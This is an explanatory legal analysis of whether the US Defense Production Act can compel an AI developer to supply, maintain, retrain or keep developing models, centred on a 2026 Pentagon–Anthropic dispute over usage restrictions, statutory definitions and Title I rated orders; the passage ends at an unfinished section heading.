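# Whether wartime production laws can compel the continued development and maintenance of AI models

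## The Defense Production Act, AI models and the dispute of February 2026

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a US law that lets the President direct and fund private industry for national defense. Presidents have mostly used it for physical goods such as metals, munitions and medical supplies. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, threatened to use it on Anthropic, which trains the AI model Claude, because Anthropic would not drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude.

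A government can order more shells from a shell factory. The drawings and machines exist, the workers have made the same shell before, and an inspector can check each new one against the specification. Supplying more copies of an existing AI model is in one way even easier, since a copy costs almost nothing. But the next version of the model has not been designed, and the people who would have to design it work for the company that is refusing. No court has decided whether a production law can make a company do that work, or even maintain the existing model.

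### What the Act does

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. It drew on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, under which the Roosevelt administration had told manufacturers what to make first and decided who could have scarce materials. The original Act had seven titles. Congress let four lapse in 1953, including those that let the government fix wages and prices and requisition property, which means taking or using it by compulsion, normally for compensation.

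Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I covers orders to companies. Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies for firms that expand the supply of what the country needs for its defense. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power to gather information from industry. Most of the Act has an expiry date, which Congress has changed many times.

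The Act's powers to compel companies are in Title I, and there are three. The priorities power lets the President put a government order, known as a rated order, ahead of a company's other business. Compelled acceptance goes further and makes a company take an order it would rather refuse, if it is capable of filling it. The allocation power lets the President direct who receives materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls the priorities power the Act's workhorse, regularly used for defence procurement, including software. The other two powers have been used less. The government used them to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used them to redirect vaccines and test kits to domestic needs during the coronavirus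 pandemic.

Presidents now use the Act in large part to fund industry. In June 2026 President Trump used it to boost weapon supplies after the war with Iran depleted US stocks, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes about $30.4 billion under the Act, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, the Congressional Research Service reports. By comparison, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since 2020, most of it for the pandemic. Some of the money now goes to energy, including a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, as Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports. In *The Defense Production Act*, Colin Grabow (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that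 presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a way to subsidise favoured industries.

The government compels unwilling companies much less often than it subsidizes willing ones, and before 2026 no administration had tried to compel an AI company that had refused. The Biden administration did use Title VII of the Act in an executive order, since rescinded, that required companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and handling of model weights. Rozenshtein thinks that precedent makes it harder to argue that AI lies outside the Act altogether. The precedent doesn't show that the government can order an AI company to build something.

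### How a developer makes a model and keeps it up

A developer, the company that trains and maintains an AI model, works in stages, some of which can be specified in advance more fully than others.

The first is pre-training. The developer has a neural network predict, piece by piece, what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch, software adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve the predictions a little. The final numbers are the model weights, which are enough to run the model with suitable software and chips. Once the developer has settled a recipe (which data and in what mixture, how large a network, how fast to adjust it), running it again resembles production, since it takes chips, electricity and engineers who can restart whatever fails. Settling the recipe for a better model is research. Staff try ideas on small models, then commit a great deal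 of computing power to a full-size model, where the earlier results sometimes don't hold.

Later training turns a predictor of text into something people can use. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, sets it tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. The developer also adds most of the trained safeguards at this stage, meaning refusals and other limits on behaviour that are encoded in the weights. Some of this work repeats a known procedure on a new model. But training that changes one behaviour can disturb others, and somebody has to decide what a good answer is, notice what has gone wrong and think of a remedy, all of which would be hard to specify in a purchase order.

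The next stage, evaluation, is routine when it means running a fixed set of tests, but not when it means working out what a new model might do that the old tests would miss. Serving the model means loading the weights onto chips and answering requests. This is demanding engineering, but the developer does it every day, and of all the stages it looks most like running a factory line or a power station.

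Maintenance is the work that keeps a released model usable: fixing faults, answering new attacks, updating its knowledge and adapting it to new hardware and software. Anthropic later sued over the government's actions, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the versions of Claude that the military uses are maintained, based on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. According to that evidence, a deployed model does not degrade or change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic trains a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than issuing patches as with ordinary software. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

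Developers often build a replacement by training existing weights further, which costs far less than a fresh pre-training run. Either approach produces new weights, and someone has to check the model's behaviour again. Maintenance that leaves the weights unchanged, such as fixing the serving software or moving the model to new chips, therefore mostly follows known methods. Maintenance that changes them involves the same judgement calls as later training, especially when the fault is new.

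Continued development goes beyond maintenance and consists of the research and training that produce a better or different model. The two overlap. A developer that retrains a model to resist a new kind of attack will often improve other things in the same run, and the cheapest repair may be to finish the next model early.

### The quarrel over "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By summer 2025, Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, supplied a separate line of models called Claude Gov to national security users, and had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous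 warfare.

These were usage restrictions, which a developer writes into its contract or policy rather than into the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see how the military used Claude. Lifting them would not have changed the software. The two sides were arguing about the contract, not about whether the model's trained safeguards would have interfered with the same uses.

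The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for Pentagon staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

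On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. Hegseth also wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the department could not work with models "months or years old". The 30-day requirement had no part in the dispute with Anthropic, but it matters a great deal for what compulsion could achieve. The department said it needed a steady supply of new models, and by its own rule a copy of Claude from February 2026 would have been out of date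 before the end of the year.

The Pentagon argued that elected and appointed officials decide, within the law, how the country fights, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses can veto their decisions. In a later court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A military planner would understandably dislike that. Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, sharply criticize what the government did next, but they accept the underlying worry that a vendor that can restrict uses by its own decision during operations is a single point of failure, whatever its intentions.

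Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but wrote that current models could not reliably select and engage targets with no human involved. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life, at a scale that existing law did not foresee. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit surveillance that Anthropic thought was lawful only because the law was out of date. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

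### The ultimatum and the switch

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had not raised any. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

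Accounts of the second threat vary. The wording just given comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who was in the room, and the government did not dispute it in court. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cited people familiar with the meeting, who understood that the Pentagon would use the software with or without the company's agreement. Amodei wrote of a threat "to force the safeguards' removal", which could suggest retraining, although the same statement uses "safeguards" for the two contractual exceptions. On the whole, the evidence points to a demand about contract terms, but nobody published a draft order, so this is an interpretation of a verbal threat.

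In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, two Democratic senators with committee responsibility for the Act, answered that Congress had passed it to mobilise the country's resources in emergencies and protect national security. The Pentagon could have replied that this was such a case. In his January strategy, Hegseth had described military AI as a race and told staff to weigh its risks as if the country were at war.

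On 26 February Amodei refused and said that the two threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The conflict is real but perhaps a little less stark than he suggested, because a buyer can badly need a product and still distrust the firm that makes it.

The next day the administration chose between them. At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, adding, "We don't need it, we don't want it". An order under the Act would have had to rest on the opposite premise. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about a revised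 contract draft, saying the two sides were "very close here". Courts have since divided over the designation. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reported a defeat for the company in September.

The dispute came closest to the subject of compelled maintenance on 27 February, when Hegseth declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months while the military moved to a replacement. Trump warned of civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in that period. Neither of them named a law that would oblige Anthropic to keep working, and the question was not tested because Anthropic was willing to continue. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company offered its models at nominal cost "with continuing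 support from our engineers" for as long as the transition required. The mention of engineers suggests that both sides expected the models to need some maintenance, even over a few months.

The government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but did not use it. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the government had invoked the Act to compel Anthropic or any other AI developer to supply, alter or improve a model. Trump did invoke the Act on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

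The administration has turned to tools other than the Act for AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also calls for models from several vendors and for ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. It does not mention the Act. Its clauses would protect the government against interference with a model it already has, but would not by themselves produce a new one. In October, Michael threatened uncooperative AI companies with export controls and other executive tools in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

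### Four demands

Invoking the Act against an AI developer could mean any of several orders, which would require different amounts of new work from the company. Rozenshtein separated three of them the day after the ultimatum: priority access, access without contractual limits, and forced retraining. A fourth, continued development, follows from the Pentagon's wish for models that are never more than a few weeks behind the public frontier.

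1. Faster access. The government wants the same model on the same terms as other customers, and wants its requests served first when computing capacity is short. The developer changes its queue and nothing else.

2. Access without usage restrictions. The weights stay as they are and the contract changes. This is probably what Hegseth had in mind in February. The dispute here is over what the product is: the government can call it the same Claude on new terms, while Anthropic can answer that an unrestricted Claude is a service it has never sold to anyone.

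3. A retrained model. The government wants different behaviour from the model itself, for example the removal of trained safeguards that make it refuse certain military tasks. Now the developer's staff have to do new technical work, and the result is a new set of weights. Still, the task has an end. Both sides could in principle write down which refusals should disappear and test whether they have.

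4. Open-ended continued development. The government wants the developer to go on producing better models, and to deliver each one as it arrives. Nobody can specify the product beforehand, because finding out what it should be is most of the work. Nor does the obligation have a natural end. A remark from a court hearing in May, in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), was that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today", and on that view an order for any named model would be stale almost as soon as the developer had filled it.

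Maintenance falls under several of these categories. Faster access and access without usage restrictions both require keeping the servers running. A repair that needs new weights is a small case of retraining the model. A standing duty to repair whatever breaks, including under new kinds of attack and on future chips, is close to a duty to continue development.

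## Whether the Act's definitions cover software and model development

Whether the government may force a developer to meet one of these four demands depends first on whether the Act applies to such demands. The Act's *Definitions* section (50 U.S.C. § 4552) covers seventeen terms. None of the entries mentions software or AI, but several are broad enough to include most of what a defence supplier does.

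How much the definitions matter depends on which power the government uses. The allocation power applies to "materials, services, and facilities", all of which section 4552 defines. The priorities power and compelled acceptance apply to "contracts or orders" that the President thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and the text excludes only employment contracts. The definitions probably still matter for these two powers, although a government lawyer could argue that an order for a new model need only promote the national defense, whether or not a model fits the definitions. When President Obama delegated these powers to six cabinet departments in 2012, he divided them by type of resource and gave the Commerce Department "all other materials, services, and facilities". An official who signs a rated order for AI relies on those words, and a court would look at them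 to see what sort of contract Congress had in mind.

Lawyers treat a definition that uses "means" as complete, and one that uses "includes" as an open list to which a court can add similar things. The Act's definitions of materials, services, facilities and critical technology all use "includes", while those of industrial resources and national defense use "means".

### Materials and facilities

The Act's definition of "materials" includes raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and "items of supply", as well as "any technical information or services ancillary to the use of" them.

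In everyday speech an AI model is a product, and a military that receives a copy of the weights has been supplied with something. However, courts often interpret a general word in light of the words listed with it. Here those include minerals, metals and components, which are physical goods, whereas a model's weights are a file of numbers. The list is not exhaustive, though, and the government regularly uses the priorities power to buy software, which suggests that the Act covers more than physical goods.

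The phrase about technical information fits weights badly, even though it seems the obvious place for them. A tank's repair manual is ancillary to the use of the tank, but weights are what the customer wants in the first place. One could call weights ancillary to the use of the chips they run on, but the same reasoning would make a film ancillary to the projector. The government could also argue that "ancillary" qualifies only "services", so technical information of any kind counts. The grammar allows that reading, but it would make every technical document in the country a "material", which is probably more than Congress intended.

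The phrase covers the know-how that goes with a copy of the weights, such as the settings and instructions for running it. Since it refers to the *use* of materials, it doesn't obviously cover the training data or training method, which somebody would need to build the next model.

Materials also include critical components, which are systems and subsystems essential to "the production, repair, maintenance, or operation" of weapon systems, or of other equipment that the President has identified as essential to the national security strategy. A model that runs inside a targeting system might well qualify. This is the only definition that contains the word "maintenance", and it refers to maintaining the weapon or other equipment, not the component. The definition would therefore help the government obtain a model that keeps a weapon working, but it adds little to the case for making a developer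 maintain the model itself.

The Act defines facilities as buildings, structures and other improvements to land, along with services relating to their use, but excludes farms, places of worship and private homes. A data centre is plainly a facility, and operating the machines inside it is arguably a service relating to its use. The definition therefore helps a government that wants computing power or wants a model to process its requests. It is less useful for compelling model development, because the researchers who know how to train a model are not improvements to land.

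### Services and the word "development"

The definition of services best supports the government's case. It includes "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the development, production, processing, distribution, delivery or use of "an industrial resource or a critical technology item". The Act defines industrial resources as materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment "needed to establish or maintain an efficient and modern national defense industrial base".

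On a plain reading, this covers much of what a developer does. Answering the military's requests is effort needed for the use of a model, repairing a fault is at least incidental to its use, and a retraining run is effort needed for development or production. The model need not exist yet, because development includes the work of creating it. The word "modern" also supports a broad reading. If the defence industrial base needs up-to-date AI to count as modern, the Pentagon's demand for models no more than a few weeks behind the public frontier starts to look like a statutory need.

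A company would reply that the Act's definition of services mentions "development" but not "research". The definition of "domestic source" refers to the "research and development, engineering, manufacturing, and production activities" that a federal contract may require of a business, so Congress evidently knew the phrase and knew that government contracts can call for research. The government can answer that "any effort that is needed for" development must include the research that comes first. This answer seems strong for research aimed at a particular model, such as experiments to find out why a planned version keeps failing a test. It is weaker for research whose result nobody can specify, because then there is no industrial resource that the effort is needed for.

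The definitions of "services" and "industrial resources" are also circular. Services include the effort of developing an industrial resource, and industrial resources include services, so the effort of developing a service is a service. Read literally, the definitions would exclude little of what a defence supplier does. A judge could accept that result or treat it as a sign that the literal reading is wrong.

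In 2009 Congress added effort needed for "other national defense programs and activities" to the definition of services. Under this wording, the government would only need to show that the work on a model serves a national defense programme, not that the model is an industrial resource or a critical technology item.

### What counts as national defense

The Act limits national defense to "programs for military and energy production or construction", certain aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", plus emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The 1950 version covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added space in 1970, energy production in 1980, disaster preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Grabow complains of an "ever-expanding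 definition", which may be fair as a criticism of policy, but the expansions that Congress enacted bind courts, unlike those that presidents have added by stretching the words.

Supplying Claude to military users fits the Act's definitions fairly easily. Continued development of a general-purpose model is harder to fit, because the next version will mostly serve civilians. Steel also mostly serves civilians, but the government can order just the tonnes that go into tanks. It can't divide a research programme that way, because the work that makes a model better at analysing intelligence reports may also make it better at marking homework. The government could limit its order to a military line such as Claude Gov, though that line presumably depends on the same underlying research.

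The 2012 delegation also lets officials use these powers only for programmes that the Secretary of Defense, or in some fields another secretary, has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. That determination would be easy to write for a copy of Claude on a classified network. An order to keep improving Claude indefinitely would need a determination for a programme that covers indefinite improvement.

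### Whether AI is a critical technology under the Act

The definition of critical technology includes any technology the President has designated as "essential to the national defense". No president appears to have designated AI in this way.

Some official documents come close to designating AI as a critical technology. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, Institute for Law & AI, 2024) points out that the National Science and Technology Council put AI on its list of critical and emerging technologies in 2022. But the designation has to come from the President, not the council, and the list covers technologies "potentially significant" to national security, which is a weaker standard than essential. The Commerce Department called its 1994 survey of the industry a critical technology assessment of the US artificial intelligence sector,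 but that title isn't a designation either.

The definition's history makes it harder to rely on such lists. Until 2009, a technology also counted if it appeared in certain plans that other statutes required. Congress then removed that route and kept the President's designation. The government could still argue that "includes" leaves room for technologies that no president has designated, but because Congress removed the other route, a court might not accept that argument.

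AI's absence from the President's list of critical technologies matters less than it might seem. The definition sets no criteria or procedure, so a president could add AI with a signature. The government can also rely on industrial resources or the 2009 addition to services, neither of which depends on a designation. Even if AI were designated, the government would still have to show that model weights are materials, because a critical technology *item* "means materials directly employing, derived from, or utilizing" the technology.

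### Five things measured against the definitions

The table applies the definitions to five things a government might want. The ratings are judgements about the wording alone, not about what a Title I order may require of a company that refuses.

| What the government wants | Closest definition | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Materials, as a "product" or "item of supply" | Fairly well. The list is open, but most of its examples are physical. |
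| Running the model | Services, as effort needed for "use" or "delivery"; facilities, for the data centre | Very well. |
| A security fix | Services, as effort "incidental to" use | Very well if the weights stay the same. Otherwise about as well as a retraining run. |
| A retraining run | Services, as effort needed for "development" or "production" | Well, provided the government can name the model and the defence programme that needs it. |
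| Open-ended research | Services, through "development" or the 2009 addition | Weakly. "Research" is missing, no item is identifiable in advance, and much of the benefit is civilian. |

A company that accepts a duty to fix security faults may find that retraining the model is the only effective fix for a new kind of attack, and the Act's definition of services does not distinguish between fixing faults and retraining.

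### The broad reading and the narrow one

Lawyers were arguing about how broadly to read the Act's definitions well before the Pentagon's ultimatum. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), James Baker, a former judge who teaches at Syracuse University, concludes that the Act "has broad scope and applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI". He grants that Congress drafted it "with steel and tanks in mind", but Congress has since renewed it more than fifty times and extended it to critical infrastructure and critical technologies.

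This is persuasive about scope. Congress had plenty of chances to confine the Act to physical goods and kept adding to it instead. One of the additions, the definition of critical infrastructure, expressly covers systems "whether physical or cyber-based", which is hard to square with a law about tangible things only. (The other side can answer that Congress knew how to include non-physical things and did so in that definition, not in the one for materials.)

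Baker's examples are more modest than the conclusion. They include priority for government orders of chips, priority access to cloud computing in a crisis, electricity for server farms and guaranteed purchases of labelled data. Nearly all of these are inputs to AI, and most are things a supplier already sells. Baker also imagines that Washington might want to mobilise companies and universities "to provide AI services" after a rival country makes a sudden breakthrough. But Baker advises clarifying the law before that happens, and doubts whether the current text lets the government demand products a company doesn't ordinarily make. Baker also lists likely legal challenges, the first of which is that the government has gone beyond the national defense. So even the broad reading, as its best-known advocate presents it, is mainly a claim that AI companies are subject to the Act, not that the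 Act can make them invent things.

Ashley Mehra (2025) reads the Act narrowly in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra argues that the Act's text and seventy years of practice concern the supply of tangible things in emergencies, and that "military and energy production or construction" naturally suggests making weapons and securing fuel. Mehra adds that AI is "not in short supply" and that an order aimed at "abstract knowledge" falls outside the Act. Mehra would also require a clear connection between any presidential order and the statute's purposes, a test taken from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had based on a procurement law.

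Recent practice gives Mehra some support. The October 2026 use of the Act, for example, was about fuel, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The point about shortage is also a good one. The Act makes most sense when something is in short supply, and in February 2026 the Pentagon had a supplier and a working model but objected to the terms.

The narrow reading has weaker support in the text. Mehra concentrates on the definition of national defense and hardly deals with the definition of services, where "any effort" and "development" appear. Mehra's history also includes President Carter's use of the Act to fund work on synthetic fuels and President Reagan's use of it for research and development on rare earth mining, fibre optics and microelectronics. But it includes no case of a president forcing a company to do research. The research cases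 look like funding, and the Act is also most explicit about research in its funding provisions. Title III provides for loans to businesses, "including nonprofit research corporations", for "the development of technological processes", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. Title I has no equivalent. A company could argue from that contrast that Congress considered research and chose to fund it rather than compel it, which would be a better argument than one based on tangibility.

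Mehra was also writing about an order that rested partly on concerns such as discrimination and lost jobs. A Pentagon order for military AI would pass the connection test much more easily. Mehra's list of lawful uses includes requiring developers "to evaluate and train their AI models" to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks. So even Mehra's narrow reading in effect accepts that the President could order some retraining if the defence purpose is specific. The two readings therefore differ less over Anthropic than their conclusions suggest. Under both, the government could plausibly claim the power to order a defined piece of work on a model, but neither shows how the definitions cover a duty to keep discovering better models.

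Rozenshtein wrote that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". That seems right for the definitions, though they appear to favour the government somewhat on everything short of open-ended research.

### What the 2023 executive order proved

The government has formally used the Act on AI developers as a group only once in recent times. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to demand reports on training runs, safety tests and model weights from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. These are powerful general models with both civilian and military uses. Commerce began requiring the reports by late January 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

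The order invoked the Act without naming a provision. Bullock and colleagues infer that it relied mainly on section 705, in Title VII, because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" matches that section and because the Commerce Secretary publicly described the exercise as a survey. Section 705 lets the President require reports and inspect books and premises when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, or to study how well US industry can support the national defense. Baker had suggested two years earlier that the government could use the section to follow AI research and anticipate breakthroughs.

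Critics objected that a production law is for producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both objections weak, because Section 705 doesn't require an emergency and safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection moulding. They cite as a precedent a 2018 government study of the supply chain for the C-17 military transport plane, which included more than ten pages on physical and cyber security. They were less comfortable with the duty to report on an "ongoing basis", since earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single moment. Mehra thought the whole section unlawful, partly because the information seemed more useful for future regulation than for defence supply. Nobody had sued by July 2024, so the order's survival for fifteen months shows what the executive branch was willing to assert but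 doesn't establish that a court would accept it.

If a court had upheld the Biden administration's use of section 705, the ruling would have put AI developers within the industry whose capacity the government may study for defence purposes, and so within the Act. But section 705 gives the government a right to learn what companies are doing, and a company that had cancelled its next model could have complied by reporting the cancellation. Section 705 also applies without any finding that a training run is a "service" or that weights are "materials", so the ruling would have left both questions unresolved.

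### What the pending bills imply

Some members of Congress have since tried to write AI into the Act. On 24 March 2026, a month after the ultimatum, Representative Stephen Lynch introduced H.R. 8053, the *DPA Emerging Technology Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, which coordinates use of the Act across government. The subcommittee would study "covered technology" and define that term itself, after considering whether to include AI, robotics, and other fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors.

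The bill is weak evidence of whether the Act already covers AI. Anthropic's lawyers might say it shows that AI is not in the Act yet, while the government might say AI must already be relevant, since otherwise a committee under the Act would have no reason to study it. But courts give little weight to bills that Congress hasn't passed, and this one leaves section 4552 unchanged and adds no power to order anything. It also treats AI mostly as a tool that could make agencies and industries more efficient and help fill gaps in supply chains, and hardly at all as a product that the government might requisition or command. The most useful evidence in the bill is that its drafters had a list of technologies with AI at the top and still did not add AI to the definition of critical technology.

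AIP's *Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act of 2025* (2025) describes an earlier bill that would make designated AI infrastructure projects a national defense priority. The bill would cover physical projects, which fit the Act's definitions more easily than software and model development do.

Lynch's subcommittee now also appears in H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a much larger bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April. Other parts of the bill offer better clues. One clause would let agency heads with delegated Title I powers waive regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies "subject to the priorities and allocations", which suggests that the drafters think Title I already covers such technologies. For this clause, though, the bill borrows a separate definition of critical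 technologies from the Act's rules on foreign investment. Under another clause, agencies spending the Act's money on software should buy commercial off-the-shelf products wherever practicable. The drafters evidently think the Act can pay for software, and they prefer software that already exists.

The larger bill would also tighten Title I by deleting "or appropriate" from "necessary or appropriate", so that a president would have to find an order necessary. It would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted the bill's text in June as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, but as of mid-August the bill had no companion in the Senate.

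Congress will probably have to return to the Act soon. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft stopgap spending law, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law, signed in September, funds the government until 11 December. But neither Lynch's bill nor the larger one would change the definitions of materials, services or critical technology, so a court would still have to decide whether "any effort" needed for "development" includes the research behind a model that nobody has designed.

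## What a Title I order could require of an AI company

Even if the Act's definitions cover a piece of AI work, the government still has to ask for it in an order that Title I allows. The three Title I powers come from one sentence in 50 U.S.C. § 4511 (*Priority in contracts and orders*).

The sentence first gives the President the priorities power, which lets him require that work under contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" come before work under any other contract. "For the purpose of assuring such priority", he can also compel "any person he finds to be capable" to accept and perform such a contract. Finally, the allocation power lets him allocate materials, services and facilities, and decide the "manner", "conditions" and "extent" of each allocation.

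The phrase about assuring priority ties the power to compel acceptance to the power to put government orders first. If suppliers could decline government orders, they could avoid the priorities power by selling everything to other customers. A developer could argue that compelled acceptance exists only to prevent this, and doesn't apply to a company that has capacity for the work but objects to the terms. Anthropic was in that position in February 2026, since its dispute was over terms rather than capacity. A court might answer that a rejected order has no priority at all, so compelling acceptance does assure priority.

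Section 4511 also bars the President from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would disrupt the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. This limit doesn't affect ordinary orders for the military. It mentions only materials, and Congress didn't change that when it added services to the allocation power in 1991, so the government might avoid the limit by calling a model a service.

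### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department administers the priorities power through rules called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which it evidently wrote with factories in mind. *Defense Priorities & Allocations System for the Contractor* (2014), a supplier training course from the Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), advises companies to build the system into their production planning. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to a production plan is the software that allocates chips among users' requests.

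The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* rules require a rated order to support a programme that officials have already approved. According to Baker, Commerce has authorised four agencies to place rated orders: the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. The Pentagon places about 300,000 a year, nearly all of them routine, and a contracting officer can sign one without a White House announcement. Trump changed some delegations of Title I powers in September 2026, but the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) concerns only energy.

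Each order is rated either DO, for work critical to national defense, or DX, for work of the highest urgency. DX orders take priority over DO orders, which take priority over all unrated business, and orders with the same rating rank equally. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve a DX rating. Baker writes that the under secretary for acquisition must approve a DO rating. This presumably means approving a programme, since nobody could review 300,000 orders one by one.

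The order also needs a delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), an authorised signature and a statement that it is a rated order "certified for national defense use", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations. The company then has to answer within 15 working days for a DO order or 10 for a DX order, with written reasons for any rejection, according to GE Aerospace's *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012), a set of terms for the engine maker's suppliers. Agencies can set a separate time limit for emergency preparedness orders. A company that can't meet the delivery date must offer the earliest date it can meet.

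A company must generally accept a rated order, but § 700.13 of the rules lets it refuse on certain grounds. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) and the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), they were:

1. The buyer won't or can't meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
2. The company doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
3. The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
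4. The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. (This ground doesn't work against the US government.)
5. Accepting would violate another Commerce order or regulation under the Act or the Selective Service Act, the military draft law.

All five apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", according to the copy of the rules from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. So Hegseth's department could have sent Anthropic a rated order, but only the Commerce Department, or Trump himself, could have taken away the company's grounds for rejecting it.

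Once a company accepts a rated order, it has to rearrange its other work, but only as far as needed to meet the delivery date. It passes the rating on to its suppliers, who must then give the order the same priority. Section 707 of the Act protects it from damages claims by customers whose work it delays. The company can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. Baker finds nothing in the Act that requires a company to sell below fair market value, but adds that it's unclear how to determine that value in an emergency.

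Wilful refusal is a crime, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* section. The maximum penalty under the Act is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, according to FindLaw's copy of a parallel Energy Department rule. The fine is trivial for a company with a contract worth up to $200 million, but a prison term would matter to its executives, and a company that ignores an injunction risks contempt of court. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected that a developer would therefore comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days.

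### An order for computing capacity

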